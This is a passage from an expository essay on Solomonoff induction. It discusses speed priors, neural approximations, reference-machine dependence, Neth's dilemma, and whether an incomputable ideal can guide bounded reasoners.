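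Fixed limits also force the programmer to guess how long the right program is and how much time it needs. Levin search, named after Leonid Levin, avoids the guess by running programs in phases and giving shorter programs more time. In phase $i$, every program $p$ of length $\ell(p) \le i$ bits gets $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps. In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. The next phase doubles these allowances and admits programs that are one bit longer. An $\ell$-bit program that needs $t$ steps finishes in the first phase $i$ for which $i \ge \ell + \log_2 t$. If no program is the beginning of another, phase $i$ takes at most $2^i$ steps in total, so the search up to that point takes at most about $4 \cdot 2^{\ell} \cdot t$ steps. For a 40-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, this bound is about $4 \times 10^{15}$.

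In 2002 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber turned this search into a prior, which he called the speed prior. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, worked out how well it predicts and how long it takes to compute. They also proposed a variant with a simpler formula:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

Here $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling a program's running time now reduces its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. Schmidhuber's own prior has $2^{-2\ell(p)}$ in the numerator, up to a constant factor, so it penalises length more heavily. The table compares a short, slow program (20 bits and a million steps) with a longer, faster one (30 bits and 1,000 steps). In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data.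 In exponential time, each additional symbol multiplies the number of steps, and in doubly exponential time, the exponent itself grows exponentially.

| Prior | Weight of a program | Weight of the short, slow program relative to the other | Time to compute the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff | $2^{-\ell}$ | 1,024 times as much | No algorithm computes it |
| Schmidhuber | $2^{-2\ell}/t$ | About 1,049 times as much | Exponential, but polynomial on data that a polynomial-time program prints |
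| Filan and colleagues | $2^{-\ell}/t$ | About the same | Doubly exponential, but exponential on such data |

Dividing each program's weight by its running time makes the prior computable. Programs that need more than $T$ steps to print $x$ contribute at most $1/T$ in total to $S(x)$, so running every program for $T$ steps gives $S(x)$ to within $1/T$. No algorithm can give such an error bound for $M$.

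The predictions remain good for sources that are quick to compute. Suppose a 100-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to print $n$ symbols. After a million symbols its weight in $S$ is $2^{-100}/10^{12}$, so the total log loss is at most about 140 bits, compared with 100 for Solomonoff's prior. The extra loss keeps growing, but only logarithmically with the length of the data. For random sources whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time, Filan and colleagues prove that the variant's expected loss is at most order $\sqrt{n \log n}$ greater than that of a predictor who knows the source. For Schmidhuber's prior they prove a similar bound only when the source is deterministic, and leave the random case open.

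The guarantee is worthless for slow sources. If a program takes $2^n$ steps to print $n$ symbols, the same calculation allows a loss of one bit per symbol, which is no better than treating each symbol as a coin toss. The speed prior thus assumes that the world is unlikely to produce strings that take long to compute. It gives all the strings that no program can print within $t$ steps a combined probability of at most $1/t$.

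Neither speed prior is computable in polynomial time, and Putnam's construction shows why. If one were, the sequence that always contradicts its forecasts would also be computable in polynomial time. But the prior makes few errors on sequences computable in polynomial time, and it would make an error at nearly every step of this one. More generally, a predictor that learns every pattern of a certain difficulty must be harder to compute than those patterns.

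Hutter also designed AIXItl, a bounded version of AIXI that considers only decision programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl admits only programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Each decision takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, which exceeds $10^{300}$ for 1,000-bit programs. A computer performing $10^{18}$ operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed about $4 \times 10^{35}$ by now, enough for one decision with 118-bit programs, even if each program needed only a single step.

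### Networks trained on random programs

Drawing samples from the truncated prior takes much less computation than calculating it. One flips coins to write a program, runs it, and records the output. Grau-Moya and colleagues produced training data for neural networks in this way. A network receives a sequence one symbol at a time and predicts each next symbol, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the log loss. Average loss is lowest when the predictions match those of the distribution that generated the sequences. A perfectly trained network would therefore make the same predictions as the truncated prior, rescaled to correct for the missing probability, without having to run any programs.

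The programs were written in a language with seven instructions. Each ran for up to 1,000 steps on 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. The team trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, for 500,000 rounds of 128 sequences, then tested them on 6,000 sequences. Larger networks generally predicted better, and all of them beat a baseline calculated from the prior probability of the program behind each sequence, after removing its redundant instructions. This is an achievement because the networks never saw the programs. But the exact prior would also beat the baseline, by an unknown margin, because it adds up the probabilities of all the programs that print a sequence, so the result does not show how close the networks came to Solomonoff's forecasts.

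A separate experiment used sources in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend on a varying number of recent symbols. The optimal predictor for these sources is known and computable. After training on them, the largest transformer (the type of network behind current language models) matched the optimal predictor, and the largest LSTM, an older type that carries a memory from step to step, came close. Networks can evidently learn to average over many hypotheses as a Bayesian would. But on test sequences of 1,024 symbols, rather than the 256 used in training, the transformers failed, while the LSTMs did better. This is a serious weakness in an approximation to Solomonoff induction, because the theory's main theorems are about the long run.

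Transformers trained only on random programs also became slightly more accurate at 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that such data contain patterns worth learning, but concede they cannot guarantee that their networks share the universality of Solomonoff induction.

Their convergence argument assumes perfect training. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) study what happens when training falls slightly short. Let $\eta$ be the number of bits by which a network's total log loss exceeds that of the ideal mixture, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture. Averaged over all sources, weighted by their prior probabilities, the total extra squared error of the forecasts is at most about $0.69\,\eta$. On a single source $\mu$, however, the extra error can be of order $\eta \cdot 2^{K(\mu)}$, and Li and Teng prove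 that infinitely many sources allow errors of this size.

Li and Teng's construction puts the errors on a sequence so improbable that they barely affect the average loss. Suppose the mixture gives a string $y$ a small probability $q$, and choose one particular continuation of $y$. The approximate predictor copies the mixture everywhere except on this continuation, where it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for each of the next $N$ symbols. This raises its average loss by at most $qN$ bits. If $q = 2^{-30}$ and the allowed increase $\eta$ is 0.01 bits, $N can be more than ten million. The predictor then stays within 0.01 bits of the ideal average loss, but guesses blindly ten million times in a row if the sequence follows this continuation. The paper is a preprint, and Li and Teng state that they used AI tools to develop and draft the proofs, which they then checked, but this construction is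 short enough to verify by hand.

Exact Solomonoff induction has a regret bound on every sequence, but a good average score in training does not guarantee a comparable bound. Li and Teng suggest taking a fraction $\lambda$ of the training data from a family of sources that are important but rare. The average extra error on that family is of order $\log(1/\lambda) + \eta/\lambda$, however rare the family was before. But the quality of the predictions then depends on which sources the trainer chose to protect.

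Networks may also favour simple hypotheses before any training. Mingard and colleagues investigated this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), which Sterkenburg discusses as a recent example of the appeal to Solomonoff. They studied networks that compute Boolean functions, which turn a row of zeros and ones into a single zero or one. They repeatedly set a network's parameters at random and estimated the probability of each function $f$ from how often the network computed it. This probability follows $2^{-\tilde K(f)}$, where $\tilde K$ measures how short a Lempel–Ziv compression program can make a description of the function. The pattern depended little on how they drew the parameters.

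The formula resembles Solomonoff's weights, and Mingard and colleagues present $\tilde K$ as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. But Lempel–Ziv compression relies on repeated stretches, so it would barely shorten the digits of π, although a short program prints them. Other measures of complexity gave similar results, but any computable measure will miss some patterns. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding is interesting and possibly significant, but he doubts that it helps to call this preference an approximation to a universal one. He thinks the useful question is which kinds of data suit this preference.

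### The choice of reference machine

Each of these approximations depends on a programming language, as does the exact theory. The standard defence of the exact theory relies on the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running an interpreter, so if interpreters of at most $c$ bits exist in both directions, no program needs to be more than $c$ bits longer on one machine than on the other. The two machines' Solomonoff priors therefore dominate each other, and their total log losses on the same data never differ by more than $c$ bits.

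But nothing limits $c$ in advance. Neth connects this with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All the emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colours for the next one. "Green" seems simpler, but only in a language that has no basic word for "grue". Likewise, a theorist could build a universal machine on which the shortest program consistent with ten zeros prints ten zeros and then ones for ever. The Solomonoff predictor for that machine can then forecast a 1 after ten zeros. Sterkenburg adds that for any particular string, one can choose two machines whose priors differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

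Approximation makes this dependence worse. Li and Teng consider a predictor trained on the mixture for one machine and tested on sources weighted according to another. The bound on its average extra error is of order $c + 4^c\,\eta$, where $c$ is the length in bits of an interpreter between the machines and $\eta$ measures the training error. With perfect training only $c$ remains, as in the exact theory. With imperfect training, a 100-bit interpreter multiplies $\eta$ by about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$. The bound is still finite and does not grow with the length of the data, but it is far too large to be reassuring.

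### Neth's dilemma

Advocates of Solomonoff induction have one answer to the objection that it depends on the choice of reference machine and another to the objection that it is incomputable. Neth argues from six premises that they cannot use both.

1. Different reference machines lead to different forecasts, and nothing in the theory singles out one machine as correct.
2. Advocates excuse this because all Solomonoff priors converge to the same forecasts as the data accumulate.
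3. No reasoner can compute a Solomonoff prior, and advocates excuse this because computable approximations exist.
4. A usable approximation is a computable probability distribution.
5. Every computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and different approximations may do so for different sequences.
6. If two distributions disagree about which events have probability zero, nothing guarantees that their forecasts converge.

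It follows that anyone who relies on approximations cannot dismiss the choice of machine by appealing to convergence, because convergence requires the theory to be essentially uncomputable.

The fourth premise excludes semimeasures because of the betting argument against them, and it requires computability because an approximation is meant to produce forecasts people can use. The fifth comes from Putnam's construction. If a predictor gave positive probability to the sequence that defeats it, it would eventually learn that sequence, so it must give that sequence probability zero.

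The second and sixth premises depend on absolute continuity. A distribution $p$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $p'$ if every event with positive probability under $p$ also has positive probability under $p'$. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if this condition holds, then with probability 1 according to $p$, the total variation distance between the two shrinks to zero as both are updated on the same data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event, including events about the infinite future. Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they satisfy the condition in both directions. Neth acknowledges that they may still fail to converge for exceptional sequences of data.

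Two computable predictors may fail the condition. Suppose Anna gives probability 1/2 to "all zeros" and 1/2 to a fair coin, while Ben gives 1/2 to "alternating 0101…" and 1/2 to a fair coin. If the data come from a fair coin, both will almost certainly end up forecasting one half. If the data are all zeros, Anna becomes nearly certain that the zeros will never stop, while Ben rules out alternation after the second zero and forecasts one half from then on. He gives endless zeros probability zero, so the distance between their probabilities approaches 1, its maximum. Anna's own prior gave this outcome a probability of 1/2. Neth reports that Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved a general result in 2018: whenever $p$ is not absolutely continuous with respect to $p'$, $p$ gives positive probability to the two polarising in this way as the shared evidence grows.

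Two people can be polarised and still make almost the same forecasts. If one is certain of "all zeros" and the other uses Laplace's rule, their forecasts for the next symbol become almost identical on a long run of zeros. But Laplace's rule always gives endless zeros probability zero, so the distance between their probability distributions over infinite sequences stays at 1. In the cases that matter for Neth's argument, the forecasts for the next symbol also differ for ever. On the sequence that defeats an approximation $p$, $p$ never gives the correct next symbol a probability above one half, while any approximation that gave the sequence positive probability becomes almost certain of each next symbol. The theorem refutes the claim that differences must disappear, but it doesn't show that they usually persist, because it doesn't establish how likely such cases are.

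An advocate might secure convergence by accepting only approximations that agree about which events are impossible. Neth points out that these approximations would then all rule out the same computable sequences before seeing any data. This would add an assumption about the world to a theory that was supposed to assume only computability. Finding the one natural reference machine would not be enough either, because different ways of approximating the same prior may also fail to converge.

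An anonymous referee suggested that a person might also escape the dilemma by adopting a Solomonoff prior as their real prior and treating the approximations as tools for calculating and reporting it. Disagreement between two approximations would then matter no more than disagreement between two pocket calculators that round differently. Neth grants that this would work if it were possible. But he thinks it plausible that a physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior, so it is unclear whether anybody can adopt an uncomputable one.

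His reply depends on what it takes to have a prior, a question he leaves open. If a person's prior is determined by how they would bet, the reply is strong. The person will bet according to the approximation wherever it differs from $M$, and it is hard to see what would make $M$ their real prior. If accepting $M$ as the target of one's calculations is enough, the objection survives but offers little comfort, because two people could then share a prior and still bet against each other forever.

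In the preprint of his article, Neth concludes that without a principled way to choose the machine, the theory is either subjective or useless as a guide. He adds that this is a problem only for those who wanted a universal prior, and not for subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior to be free of substantive assumptions.

### Does the advice to approximate say anything?

Sterkenburg goes further, contending that every computable predictor is an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of reference machine and limits. For example, a perverse predictor might always give probability 0.9 to whichever symbol has been rarer so far. Some machine $T$ turns coin flips into sequences with exactly those probabilities. A reference machine could then read one bit and, if it is 0, pass the rest of the input to $T$. If the first bit is 1, the machine must read a very long row of further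 ones before it behaves like an ordinary universal machine. It is still universal, because it can run any program placed after that row. But if program length is capped just short of the end of the row, only $T$ contributes to the truncated prior. With suitable limits, the resulting forecasts match the perverse predictor's as closely as one likes, for as many symbols as one likes.

Sterkenburg uses this result to argue against the idea that machine learning is gradually approaching Solomonoff's ideal, since the same could be said of whatever methods researchers had developed. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that large language models' ability to learn from examples in their input may be a sign that they roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. By Sterkenburg's argument, a model that learned nothing would be just as much an approximation.

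He also considers whether researchers *should* approximate the ideal. The exact theory supports all Solomonoff predictors equally, because they all converge on every computable source. Every approximation loses this property, and the theory does not determine which approximations will do better in the time available. In his view, little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. Adding that simple hypotheses deserve more weight does not help, because every predictor favours what is simple by some measure.

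An advocate can answer that people do not choose the reference machine after seeing the predictor. Once they have fixed an ordinary programming language, the perverse predictor is no longer a good approximation within any reasonable limits, and the advice has some content. This is a fair reply to the claim that the advice is empty, but the content comes from the choice of language. Grau-Moya and colleagues in effect concede this when they observe that their random programs need not give much probability to the tasks people care about. They propose adjusting the distribution of programs to produce more relevant data, but their universality theorem allows almost any such adjustment and so gives no basis for choosing one.

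### Solomonoff's ordering

In the 1997 memoir in which he called the theory a gold standard, Solomonoff also claimed that computable measures can be partially ordered by how close they come to it. If so, the standard could guide practice even though nobody can compute it. The claim is easiest to test on data that have already arrived. The distance of a predictor $p$ from the standard is then its extra log loss, $\log_2 (M(x)/p(x))$. Nobody can calculate this, but the difference between two predictors' distances is

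$$\log_2 \frac{M(x)}{p_2(x)} - \log_2 \frac{M(x)}{p_1(x)} = \log_2 \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}$$

and $M(x)$ has cancelled out. If one predictor has lost 300 bits and another 340, the first is 40 bits closer to the standard, whatever the standard is. Solomonoff's claim is therefore correct on this reading, and Sterkenburg's trick with the reference machine cannot upset the ordering. But the standard contributes nothing to it. Any other standard would give the same ranking, which simply records who has predicted better so far.

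Dominance can provide an ordering that also covers future data. On this ordering, $p_1$ is at least as close to the standard as $p_2$ if its regret relative to $p_2$ stays below some fixed bound on every sequence. Laplace's rule and the hypothesis "alternating 0101…" are then incomparable, since each does worse than the other by an unbounded amount on some sequence. A predictor that gives half its weight to each ranks above both, because its regret relative to either is never more than one bit. Anna and Ben could resolve their disagreement in the same way, by averaging their priors. Every Solomonoff prior ranks above all the computable predictors, whatever its reference machine, so this sense of "closer to the standard" does not depend on the choice of machine.

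This gives the advice to approximate more substance than Sterkenburg allows, but a predictor moves up the ordering by adding hypotheses, which is what he thinks the advice amounts to. The ordering also has no best computable predictor, because adding the sequence that defeats a predictor to its hypotheses always produces a better one. The ordering ignores any fixed difference in loss, so a predictor that needs a trillion symbols to learn a pattern ranks equally with one that needs ten.

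## Can a standard that nobody can meet still guide a bounded reasoner?

An ordering that treats a wait of a trillion symbols the same as a wait of ten is little help to someone who needs a forecast today. Many philosophers would add that such a person has no duty to follow the theory, because "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. For example, a lifeguard who could not have reached a drowning swimmer in time did not fail in her duty. Nobody can calculate the Solomonoff predictor's forecasts, so by this principle nobody has a duty to make them, and someone who forecasts differently has done nothing wrong.

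The usual reply is that some norms evaluate a result and others tell a person what to do. "Write down the correct answer" works as a rule for marking an arithmetic exam but doesn't help a pupil taking it. If a sum is too hard for her, her wrong answer is still wrong, though she may not deserve blame. The principle that "ought" implies "can" is plausible for instructions and blame, but much less so for correctness. It is therefore a stronger objection to using Solomonoff induction as a target for reasoners to approximate than to using it as a standard for judging them.

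Nobody can compute Solomonoff's forecasts exactly, but it is sometimes possible to prove that a forecaster did worse. Suppose a forecaster has lost 300 bits on some data $x$, and someone then finds a 100-bit program that prints $x$. That program alone contributes $2^{-100}$ to $M(x)$, so the Solomonoff predictor's total loss is at most 100 bits, at least 200 fewer than the forecaster's. The discovery comes too late to improve the old forecasts, but the program is worth considering in future ones. There is no general method for proving that a forecaster came close to the standard, because that would require ruling out every undiscovered short program that prints the data.

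### Carr's defence of ideal norms

Carr (2021), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, defends ideal epistemology, the study of what a perfectly rational believer with unlimited computing power would believe. Its usual norms, which no human can satisfy, require certainty about every logical truth, infinitely precise credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1) and instant updating on new evidence. Sterkenburg compares the idea of Solomonoff induction as a gold standard to ideal epistemology.

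Carr's answer to "ought implies can" uses the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of the word "ought". On this account, an "ought" depends on a ranking of possibilities and on which circumstances the speaker holds fixed. People ought to do whatever they do in the best possibilities that those circumstances leave open. For example, Kerry ought to return her library books by six o'clock. But given that it is now 5:40 and she is an hour away, she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true, and both use the library's ranking. Similarly, people ought never to lose evidence, but given that they have forgotten some, their credences ought to fit what they remember. Carr concludes that ideal norms and norms for ordinary people share one ranking but differ in how many human limitations they hold fixed. An ideal norm may imply "can" only in the sense that satisfying it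 is metaphysically possible.

Epistemologists who study ideal reasoning already accept norms that no computer could satisfy, such as certainty about all logical truths. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it is a logical truth. An algorithm can list the logical truths one by one, but it cannot always tell that a sentence will never appear on the list. The Solomonoff prior is incomputable for much the same reason, since an algorithm can keep finding programs that print the data but cannot rule out finding more. Anyone who accepts certainty about all logical truths as an ideal therefore cannot reject Solomonoff induction just because it is incomputable.

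Carr also argues that only ideal norms can be "normatively robust", meaning independent of convention and of the context in which someone applies them. Norms for limited reasoners depend on both. People usually excuse forgetting but not wishful thinking, although both are universal, and they could have drawn the line elsewhere. Carr gives the example of a fictional mathematician who leaps directly from the axioms of arithmetic to the theorem that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference is valid, yet most people would call his belief a lucky guess. Carr explains this by the benefits of trusting one another's testimony. A community of limited reasoners can agree on only a small set of approved inferences, and many other sets would have served equally well. Reasoners without limits don't have to choose, because they can accept every valid inference.

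This defence works better for logic than for induction. Carr allows that incompatible inductive rules may be equally good guides to the truth. One person might need to see 23 quokkas with black noses, and none without, before becoming 80% confident that all quokkas have black noses, while another needs only 19. If neither rule is better, a community has to choose by convention. The choice of reference machine raises the same problem, because nothing in Solomonoff's theory singles out one machine as correct. By Carr's test, no particular Solomonoff prior is robust. Features that all Solomonoff priors share, such as giving positive weight to every computable hypothesis, may still be robust. Her argument supports Solomonoff induction as a standard only in this weaker form.

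### Solving the problem with unlimited computation first

Another defence treats Solomonoff induction as a model for understanding reasoning. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others hold that someone who cannot explain how to solve a problem even with unlimited computation does not yet understand it. For example, in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must conceal a person, because chess moves do not follow necessarily from one another as the steps of a calculation do. The automaton did conceal a person, but Poe was wrong to think that a machine could not play chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described both the complete search that would give perfect play and practical ways to shorten it. The complete search showed how a machine could play in principle, which left the problem of playing with limited computation.

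Solomonoff's formula might give induction a definite rule for forecasting data of any kind. A solution that assumes unlimited computing power can also expose faults that faster computers would not fix, since a lack of computing power cannot explain any bad answers it gives. The objection from Cartesian dualism is an attempt to find such a fault. None of this implies that engineers should imitate the unlimited solution. Yudkowsky himself doubts that attempts to approximate Solomonoff induction will discover ways to reason with little computation.

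The AI researcher Richard Ngo is sceptical even of the theory's value as a model. His essay *Against strong bayesianism* (2020) criticises the view that Bayesian reasoning defines an ideal of rationality that should inform how we think about less capable reasoners. He adapts the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about Blockhead, a machine that consists of a gigantic lookup table. If the table contained the best action for every series of inputs that could arrive within a million years, the machine would behave like a perfect reasoner for that long, but studying it would teach us nothing about reasoning, because it only looks things up. Ngo thinks the Solomonoff predictor is similar, because simulating every possible universe and discarding those that disagree with the data is a different kind of activity from thinking, even if the two would give the same answers in the infinite limit.

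The comparison with Blockhead is only partly fair. Whoever fills in Blockhead's table must already know all the right answers, whereas Solomonoff's formula is short and does not presuppose them. The regret bound derived from the formula also explains why a predictor that gives some weight to many hypotheses never does much worse than the best of them. But Ngo is right that the model omits much of what a limited reasoner has to do, such as thinking of hypotheses and deciding which calculations are worth the time, so it is useless for studying those tasks.

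A commenter on Ngo's essay defends the theory by comparing it to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine that converts heat into work with the greatest possible efficiency. Nobody can build one, but a good engine designer knows about it, and the commenter thinks people can derive helpful rules of thumb from Solomonoff induction in the same way. But the Carnot limit depends on just two temperatures. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can convert at most half of its heat into work, so a designer whose engine converts 35% knows how much room for improvement is left. A forecaster comparing forecasts with Solomonoff induction can sometimes prove that there is room for improvement, but has no general way to find out how much.

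### The problem of the second best

Using an unattainable ideal as a target raises a problem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster described in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). A perfectly efficient economy satisfies a list of conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if one of these cannot be met, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy, and meeting more of them may make matters worse. For example, a monopolist raises prices by producing too little. If its factory also pollutes a river without paying for the damage, breaking up the monopoly will increase output and therefore pollution, and the public may be worse off.

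Someone with a credence of 0.6 in claim A regards 60 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays €1 if A is true. If she also has a credence of 0.6 in not-A, she will pay €1.20 for both bets. Exactly one pays out, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such credences incoherent because they violate the laws of probability, which require credences in A and not-A to add up to 1.

Suppose an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would have credences of 0.9 and 0.1. If she corrects only her credence in A, she will pay €1.50 for the two bets and lose 50 cents. If she corrects only her credence in not-A, she will sell both bets for 70 cents, owe one euro, and lose 30 cents. Either correction makes one credence match the ideal reasoner's but increases her certain loss.

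Whether she is worse off overall depends on what she wants from her credences. The table also shows their squared error, which is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false). The last column averages the previous two, weighting the case in which A is true at 0.9, as the ideal reasoner would.

| Credences in A and not-A | Certain loss (cents) | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if A is false | Average for the ideal reasoner |
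|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 20 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 50 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 0.6 and 0.1 | 30 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.27 |
| 0.75 and 0.35 | 10 | 0.185 | 0.985 | 0.265 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |

Correcting one credence at a time increases the guaranteed loss but reduces the error that the ideal reasoner expects. Moving both credences halfway to their ideal values reduces both the loss and the expected error. But a bounded reasoner can do that only if she knows the ideal values, in which case she could adopt them.

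The philosopher Julia Staffel looks for improvements that don't require this knowledge. Her book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) develops a theory of how people can be more or less rational even though nobody is perfectly rational. According to Konek, in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Staffel shows that any incoherent credences can be moved towards coherence in a way that is guaranteed both to make them more accurate and to reduce the losses a bookmaker could inflict. Konek thinks her strategy needs a small adjustment.

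The woman in the example can lower both credences equally, which moves them straight towards 0.5 and 0.5, the closest coherent pair. At 0.55 and 0.55, her certain loss is 10 cents and her squared error is 0.505, whether or not A is true. Both keep falling until she reaches 0.5 and 0.5. Staffel and the logician Glauber De Bona measure incoherence by this kind of distance from the closest coherent credences. The guarantee requires a suitable measure of distance and moving all the credences together in the right direction, so it doesn't cover correcting them one by one.

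The guaranteed gain is also small. Her squared error falls from 0.52 to 0.50, while the ideal reasoner expects an error of only 0.18. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 are coherent, but they do not reflect whatever evidence makes A probable. Every computable probability distribution is also coherent, including those that yield absurd forecasts, so the result supports coherence as a target but gives no reason to approximate Solomonoff's prior in particular.

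An incoherent reasoner also needs a way to learn. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, point out that the standard Bayesian rule for updating is undefined for people with incoherent credences. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.5 in a claim E, and of 0.3 in both "A and E" and "not-A and E". The last two should add up to his credence in E, but they come to 0.6. When he learns E, he can divide each 0.3 by his credence in E, which gives 0.6 for both A and not-A, or by the sum of the parts, which gives 0.5 for both. The two methods always agree for coherent credences, so the standard rule gives no basis for choosing between them. De Bona and Staffel extend a betting argument for that rule to find a property that plans for updating should have, whether or not the reasoner starts out coherent.

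Babic objects that comparisons of rationality between incoherent people are "unduly sensitive to luck". The same example shows how luck can matter. Suppose the man's credences about the case in which E is false are coherent, with 0.25 for "A and not-E", 0.25 for "not-A and not-E" and 0.5 for not-E. Suppose also that he always divides by his credence in what he has learned. He will then become coherent about A if E turns out to be false, but not if it turns out to be true.

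Piecemeal improvements can also make approximations to Solomonoff's forecasts worse. Each forecast is a ratio of two running totals, so finding a program that counts towards only one of them makes that total more accurate but can make the forecast less accurate.

Ngo makes a similar point about everyday reasoning in a fictional dialogue, in which Alice tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian and Bob keeps stopping her. Ideal Bayesians never reconsider old evidence, so she proposes to ignore hers. They consider every hypothesis, so she proposes to think up as many sceptical scenarios as she can. They gain nothing by making predictions before they see the evidence, so she proposes to stop testing her ideas this way. These habits are harmless for a reasoner with unlimited computation, but they are foolish for Alice because hers is limited. The first proposal would have misled physicists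 in 1915, when Albert Einstein found that general relativity explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. His calculation rightly increased confidence in the theory, but a reasoner with unlimited computation would have learned nothing from it, having already worked out the theory's consequences.

Ngo concludes that useful advice, such as starting from base rates, should be judged on its own merits. A commenter finds it odd to disregard that one theory has produced so many useful tools. Ngo answers that people may be ignoring the theory's bad suggestions, or may have connected the good ones to it only afterwards. His answer is persuasive, because Bob rejects Alice's proposals using common sense about how much time and effort thinking takes, and the ideal does not supply that common sense.

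Carr accepts that the option closest to the ideal is not always the second best. She treats norms for people who fall short as fallback rules, like the library's rule about fines, rather than trying to derive them from the ideal. The problem of the second best therefore does not undermine her defence of ideal standards, but it does undermine the assumption that any step towards an ideal is an improvement.

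### Must an ideal be limit computable?

Leike and Hutter require any ideal for a perfect agent to be limit computable, which is a weakened form of "ought implies can". This requirement applies only to ideals that serve as targets, since a standard or a model can be useful even if nothing approaches it.

A good reason not to demand full computability is that it would rule out models researchers already use. Leike and Hutter mention that planning is undecidable even in partially observable Markov decision processes, a common model of agents that know how their world works but observe its current state imperfectly. In practice, researchers settle for approximate plans.

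Requiring a useful target to be limit computable is too strict in one way. When two actions tie exactly, an algorithm may switch between them forever and never settle on one. But Leike and Hutter observe that it doesn't matter how an agent breaks a tie, so the agent loses nothing by switching.

Limit computability is also too weak to ensure that a target is useful, because it places no restriction on the estimates that anyone will see. An algorithm could report one half for its first $10^{100}$ steps, whatever the data, and only then start to approximate Solomonoff's forecasts. Its estimates would eventually converge to the right values, but no computer that people could build would get that far.

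Sterkenburg's argument about stopping shows that the difficulty extends beyond such contrived algorithms. Someone who needs a forecast must stop calculating eventually, and any stopping rule that a computer can carry out leaves her with a computable predictor, which Putnam's argument defeats. If no computer can carry out her rule, she cannot approximate the ideal by computable means after all.

Asking for less precision does not avoid the dilemma. Suppose a bounded reasoner wants only a guarantee that her forecast is within 0.4 of the Solomonoff predictor's. On any computable sequence, that predictor's probability for the correct next symbol approaches 1, so hers would eventually rise above one half and stay there. Putnam showed that no computable predictor can do this on every computable sequence. Allowing more running time does not help either, because even a rule that doubles it with each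 new symbol is computable and so fails on some computable sequence.

This argument refutes the claim that limit computability makes universal prediction achievable. It does not show that everyone who stops early will forecast badly. A predictor with limited running time can still have a regret bound relative to every program within its limits, and the speed priors predict well when the source is quick to compute. But these guarantees come from proofs about the limited predictors themselves. Two people who stop at different points may still disagree forever, as Neth's dilemma implies. The theory also provides no way to decide whether another hour of calculation is worthwhile, because the ideal predictor never has to stop.

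## What standards have been proposed for reasoners with limited computation?

The Solomonoff predictor is often unsure which program is producing its data, but it always knows what a given program will print. Actual reasoners are unsure about both. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes someone who knows which program a computer is running but cannot predict its output. The input may depend on a coin toss she did not see. Or she may know the input, but the program computes the 87,653rd digit of π and she has not had time to do the same. She can work out the digit by thinking longer, because it follows from facts she already knows, but she cannot work out how the coin fell. Her uncertainty about the digit is an example of logical uncertainty.

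### A bet on a digit of π

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a choice between two options. One pays 1 if the $10^{100}$th binary digit of π is 1, and nothing if it is 0. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Nobody knows how to guess that digit better than chance without roughly $10^{100}$ steps of calculation, so a sensible person takes the 0.6. Bayesian decision theory assumes that a reasoner can carry out any calculation, so the only course it allows is to work out the digit and choose accordingly.

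Solomonoff induction is also unhelpful as a standard for reasoners with limited computation. A short program prints the binary digits of π, so a Solomonoff predictor that receives them as data soon assigns probability close to 1 to each correct next digit. Someone who keeps forecasting one half loses a bit per digit, so her regret relative to that predictor grows without limit, even though far enough along the sequence no one knows how to make a better forecast.

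The laws of probability also rule out her doubt. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from arithmetic alone, so every claim implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised this problem by 1950.

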